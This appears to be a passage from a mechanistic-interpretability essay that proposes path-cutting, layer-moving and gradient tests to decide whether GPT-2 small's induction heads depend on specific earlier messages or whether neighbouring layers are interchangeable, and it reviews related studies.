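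Reordering layers can also lower accuracy without showing which dependency broke. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reordered all the layers of models that classify rows of a table. Average accuracy over 60 datasets fell from 0.806 to 0.650 with the layers shuffled and to 0.682 with them reversed. Every layer still ran once, so the models depended on the order in some way. They may have needed specific messages between layers, or just the usual kind of input at each depth. The control that moves layer 8 is meant to distinguish these two possibilities.

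### Cutting one path

The path test removes a single message and leaves everything else in place. For GPT-2 small, the prompts could follow the design that Wang used for ablations, with 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and 32 different prompts. The test then has five steps:

1. Run the model normally and record every component's write and every LayerNorm scale.
2. Take what head 11 in layer 4 wrote at each position in the first block, and replace it with what the same head wrote at the same position in another prompt. Make this change only in the input to the induction heads' keys. A key that meant "preceded by A" now means "preceded by some other token".
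3. Leave the induction heads' queries and values alone, and let all other components read the original write. Let everything after the induction heads recompute.
4. In the second block, measure the induction heads' attention to the correct token, the direct effect of every component and the final logit.
5. Repeat the run with each LayerNorm scale held at its recorded value.

The change in the logit then divides into parts, much as Rushing and Nanda divided self-repair:

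change in logit = (induction heads) + (other heads) + (MLPs) + (LayerNorm).

The first three parts are changes in direct effects at the original scale, and the last is the remainder. If the later heads restore the copy, their part will be positive and close in size to what the induction heads lost.

The following numbers are invented to show how to read the result. Suppose the correct token's logit is normally 12, and the induction heads contribute 5 of that directly. For simplicity, suppose also that heads and MLPs respond the same way whether or not LayerNorm is frozen.

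| Path cut | Induction heads | Other heads | MLPs | Total, LayerNorm frozen | Total, LayerNorm free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head to the induction keys | −4.0 | +1.2 | +0.4 | −2.4 | −1.92 |
| The same, and to the keys of all other later heads | −4.0 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −3.4 | −2.97 |
| A matched head to the induction keys | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Previous-token head to the induction values | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

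With LayerNorm free, the first cut lowers the logit by only 1.92, so 2.08 of the lost 4.0 comes back. Other components wrote 1.6 of this, or 40% of the loss. The other 0.48 comes from rescaling, because the stream became shorter and the final LayerNorm multiplied the remaining logit of 9.6 by 1.05. Including the rescaling would overstate the repair at about half of the loss.

Even this 40% overstates how well the model can do without the earlier write. A backup head may be another induction head that reads the same message through its own key, which the first cut left intact. In this invented case, cutting those paths too reduces the other heads' contribution from 1.2 to 0.2, and 85% of the loss remains, which favours dependence. If the other heads still contributed 3.5 after the wider cut, that would favour interchangeability.

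The last two rows are controls. The matched head should write a vector of similar length at the same positions, without identifying the previous token, and researchers should average over several such heads. If cutting its path did as much damage, any disturbance of the keys would explain the result. The other control removes the same write from the same heads' values, which determine what they copy. A large effect there would mean that the write does more than help those heads find the right position.

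The test should also measure whether the induction heads' attention changes. If it hardly changes, another head is already supplying the previous token, as Singh and colleagues found in their small model, and one should then cut the paths from all such heads together. The message might also reach the keys indirectly, for example through the MLP in layer 4, so one should run the test once with those routes open and once with them closed.

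Researchers have tried most parts of this design separately. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* replaced the vectors on one connection at a time with their average and treated queries, keys and values separately, but in a model with only two layers. Singh and colleagues' model also had two layers, so neither model had later layers that could restore a copy.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes a useful technique for larger models, in this case vision-language models. Four heads share each set of keys in these models, so changing a key directly would affect all four. The researchers instead recomputed one head's attention scores with keys from another prompt, which left the other three heads unchanged. They also repeated their attention-blocking experiments with matched random heads or a neighbouring token.

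*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) and *From Growing to Looping* (2026) applied the layer-to-layer measurement of Csordás and colleagues to models that gain layers during training or repeat layers. That measurement can't show whether a write to the residual stream reached a query, a key or a value.

Removing a whole previous-token head is easier than cutting one of its paths, but harder to interpret. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine such heads from three models and measured how often each model's top prediction continued a repeated random sequence:

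| Model | Normal accuracy | Without previous-token heads | Without matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The Pythia result is consistent with dependence. But in OLMoE, removing random heads also destroyed most of the ability, and in OLMo there was only one percentage point to lose. The path test should use the logit or the loss, which can show partial damage, in a model that copies well to begin with.

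*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) gives an example of switching to another route in masked diffusion models, which fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides. Removing the previous-token head lowered the induction score sharply and moved the prediction towards the answer suggested by the token on the other side. In deeper models, the last layer had weaker induction-like heads, some of which read the output of the same neighbour heads in the first layer. The wider cut would remove this kind of backup.

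It is uncertain how much such backups matter in GPT-2 small. Wang measured the difference in average loss between the first and second blocks of random tokens, which shows how much the model gains from copying. Ablating the five induction heads removed 60.8% of this gain. Ablating a group of 30 heads that included them removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for matched random groups. Wang attributes the difference to redundant machinery that tests of single heads miss. But a group chosen by the strength of its links could also include heads that supply the induction heads, and removing those would lower the gain even if there were no redundancy.

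### Giving the head a different input

The test on nearby layers changes an induction head's input but not its weights. Suppose we give an induction head in layer 6 of GPT-2 small the stream as it stood before each layer in turn, and add the head's output at the usual place. If the head depends on head 11 in layer 4, its attention to the correct token should be poor on every stream up to the input of layer 4 and improve abruptly at the input of layer 5. If the layers are interchangeable, its performance should decline gradually as the stream is taken from further before or after layer 6.

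An early stream also differs from a late one in other ways. Balef and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one layer of a table model worked better on later layers than on earlier ones, so some asymmetry is likely even without dependence. The best control is to take an early stream on which the head fails and add only the missing write from layer 4. If the head then attends to the correct token, the missing write caused the failure. Another control is a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token. It can work from the embeddings alone, so it should show no abrupt change at layer 5.

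Rushing and Nanda ran a version of this test when they gave backup heads the stream that the name movers read, but name movers aren't induction heads. *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility* (2026) moved attention heads to nearby depths in SegFormer, a model that labels the regions of an image. Some heads kept their function, but in a controlled test, retraining only the moved head wasn't enough, and also adapting the step that prepared its input gave better results. The paper concludes that a head can work at another depth even though neighbouring layers are not interchangeable. So success in the nearby-layer test would support interchangeability only if the head also worked without the earlier write.

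Rushing and Nanda found self-repressing heads by feeding a head's output back into its input. If the same test made an induction head copy less, researchers would have to rule out a change in where the head attends. When the current token is A, the head's query matches positions preceded by A, and the head copies the token it finds there, B. If some of that output enters the query, the query may also match positions preceded by B, and the head may attend to the token after B instead. It would then copy B less because its attention had moved, not because B was already likely.

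Comparing how the head responds to three added vectors of equal length could separate these explanations. The vectors are the head's own output, a different vector that raises B's logit by the same amount, and a third that does not raise it. If the head refines the estimate, it should write less after either of the first two is added. If it reacts to a signal in its own output, it should respond mainly to that output. If all three vectors have the same effect, normalisation is the likely cause.

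### Measuring single writes and gradients

The largest-write test measures how concentrated the improvement is on one token:

share = (largest positive direct effect) / (sum of all positive direct effects).

If four writes change the correct logit by +3, +1, +0.5 and −1.5, the largest write's share of the total increase is 3/4.5, or 67%. Dividing by the net gain of 3 would give 100%, even though two other writes also raised the logit. Experimenters also need to decide in advance what counts as one write. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small can count as one write or as 3,072, one per neuron, and the share will usually be smaller if neurons are counted separately.

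Rushing and Nanda found that a head has a large direct effect on only a small share of tokens, which is why they studied the top 2%. This test instead measures how much of the gain on one token comes from one component. A large share doesn't prove that the component computed the answer. A late MLP may only rewrite an earlier result in directions that the unembedding can read, a problem that also affects the logit lens. The test is most useful for selecting tokens. If one head has a large share but ablating it barely lowers the final logit, the later components that restored the logit are good candidates for interchangeable steps.

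The gradient test asks by which route a head lowers the loss. For a head's write F, the predicted reduction in loss through the unembedding alone is

F·u_B − Σ p_v (F·u_v),

where u_v is the unembedding vector of token v, p_v is its current probability, and B is the correct token. LayerNorm is left out here. For the induction head in the earlier three-token example, the formula gives 1.89.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses only F·u_B and shows that it gives the leading part of the direction in which the loss falls fastest. This score is convenient for ranking heads, but it can mislead because a write that adds 2 to every logit would score 2 and leave the loss unchanged.

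The gradient through later layers also includes the effect of what other heads do with the write, so a previous-token head should show a clear reduction only when measured by this longer route. A difference between the two routes for a head would be evidence of dependence, while agreement would mean that most of the head's benefit comes directly from its own write. No published experiment appears to have compared the two routes head by head.

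Even a strong dependence can have a small gradient. If an induction head puts a share a of its attention on the correct position, that share changes with the position's score at a rate of a(1 − a). This is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when a is 0.99. A head that puts nearly all its attention on the right token will therefore seem to barely depend on the message it uses to find that token. Removing the message in stages and averaging the gradient over those stages reduces this problem.

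### When an intervention breaks too much

Every test except the two measurements puts the model in a state that ordinary text may never produce. To limit this, Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing LayerNorm, using path patching or avoiding zero ablation. The path test does all three. Researchers can also apply the change in steps, replacing 25%, 50% and 75% of the message before replacing all of it. If copying continues until the stream becomes very unusual and then fails suddenly, the failure may have little to do with the message.

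Wang's deletion experiment shows why the effect on ordinary text should be measured separately. Removing two of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's stream at every layer destroyed 92.3% of the gain from copying, while removing two random dimensions destroyed 0.2%, so the effect is specific to those two dimensions. But removing them also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, which cut the typical probability of the correct token to about a fifth of its previous value. Because the damage was so broad, the experiment can't show that one head depends on another.

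In ordinary text, a model might still predict a repeated word after researchers ablate the heads that copy exact tokens, because other heads can copy the concept. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes these two kinds of head. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the token-copying heads did not affect accuracy on synonyms, though this accuracy was low to begin with. Random tokens largely avoid the problem because they form no meaningful phrase.

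Redundancy across depth has a similar effect. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) ablated induction heads in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models. Removing the same number of these heads reduced the models' tendency to continue a sequence in order more when the heads came from all layers than when they came from only the top or bottom half. Cutting the path to just one induction head in such a model may change little, even though every induction head depends on an earlier write.

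Redundancy doesn't require dropout, but training with dropout may add to it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 this way, so its backups may partly reflect the training method. To test this directly, researchers could train two small language models that differ only in dropout and run the path test on both. Until then, they should check GPT-2 results in at least one model trained without dropout.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

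A cut might also be harmless because the researchers chose one of several sufficient circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for the circuits that five Pythia models use to copy. Given "A B C D … A B C", a model had to predict D. The search method repeatedly removed the connections that had the least effect on the output. The researchers chose the tokens in five ways, four based on how common the tokens were in the training data and one that mixed them. They ran the search three times per model for each way, which gave 75 circuits.

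The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model copied them by different mechanisms. A circuit found with one group of tokens generally worked on the others as well. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of token also gave different circuits. The researchers conclude that the search samples from many equivalent circuits instead of finding a unique one.

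Their test could have missed accuracy advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, but it could detect larger ones. The same procedure found the difference when Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two different rules and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components.

Results also depend on how a circuit is tested. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. An experiment that tests dependence between components should therefore specify the exact path, since a component can matter even if the proposed connection does not.

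The dependence claim is harder to refute if more than one path could supply what the induction heads need. If cutting one path does nothing, a defender can always propose another, and cutting enough paths will break any model. Experimenters can address both problems by choosing the set of paths on one group of prompts, testing it on another, and comparing it with equally large sets of unrelated paths. The claim then becomes that the induction heads need at least one message from a specified set, which is weaker than needing one particular head but still falsifiable.

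### Which results would support coexistence?

The two readings can both be right about one model if its copying depends on specific messages while the same layers are interchangeable for other purposes. To test this, researchers need the path test on tokens that require copying and the overwriting test on tokens that don't:

| | Neighbouring layers can replace each other on other tokens | They cannot |
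|---|---|---|
| **Copying fails after the wider cut** | Coexistence | Only the dependence claim holds |
| **Copying survives** | Only the interchangeability claim holds | Neither claim holds |

The top-left outcome would be the mixed result that supports coexistence. Any of the other three would rule out coexistence for that model and circuit, at least as a combination of these two claims. Convergence and descent could still hold in all four cases.

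Overwriting a layer with its neighbour may do little damage only because the layer does nothing useful on the tokens chosen. Researchers should therefore also delete the layer before calling the two interchangeable. If overwriting does clearly less damage than deletion, the neighbour supplies some of what the missing layer normally contributes. If both do equally little damage, the layer was dispensable on those tokens, and the apparent coexistence would consist of a circuit that acts on some tokens and a layer that does nothing on the rest.
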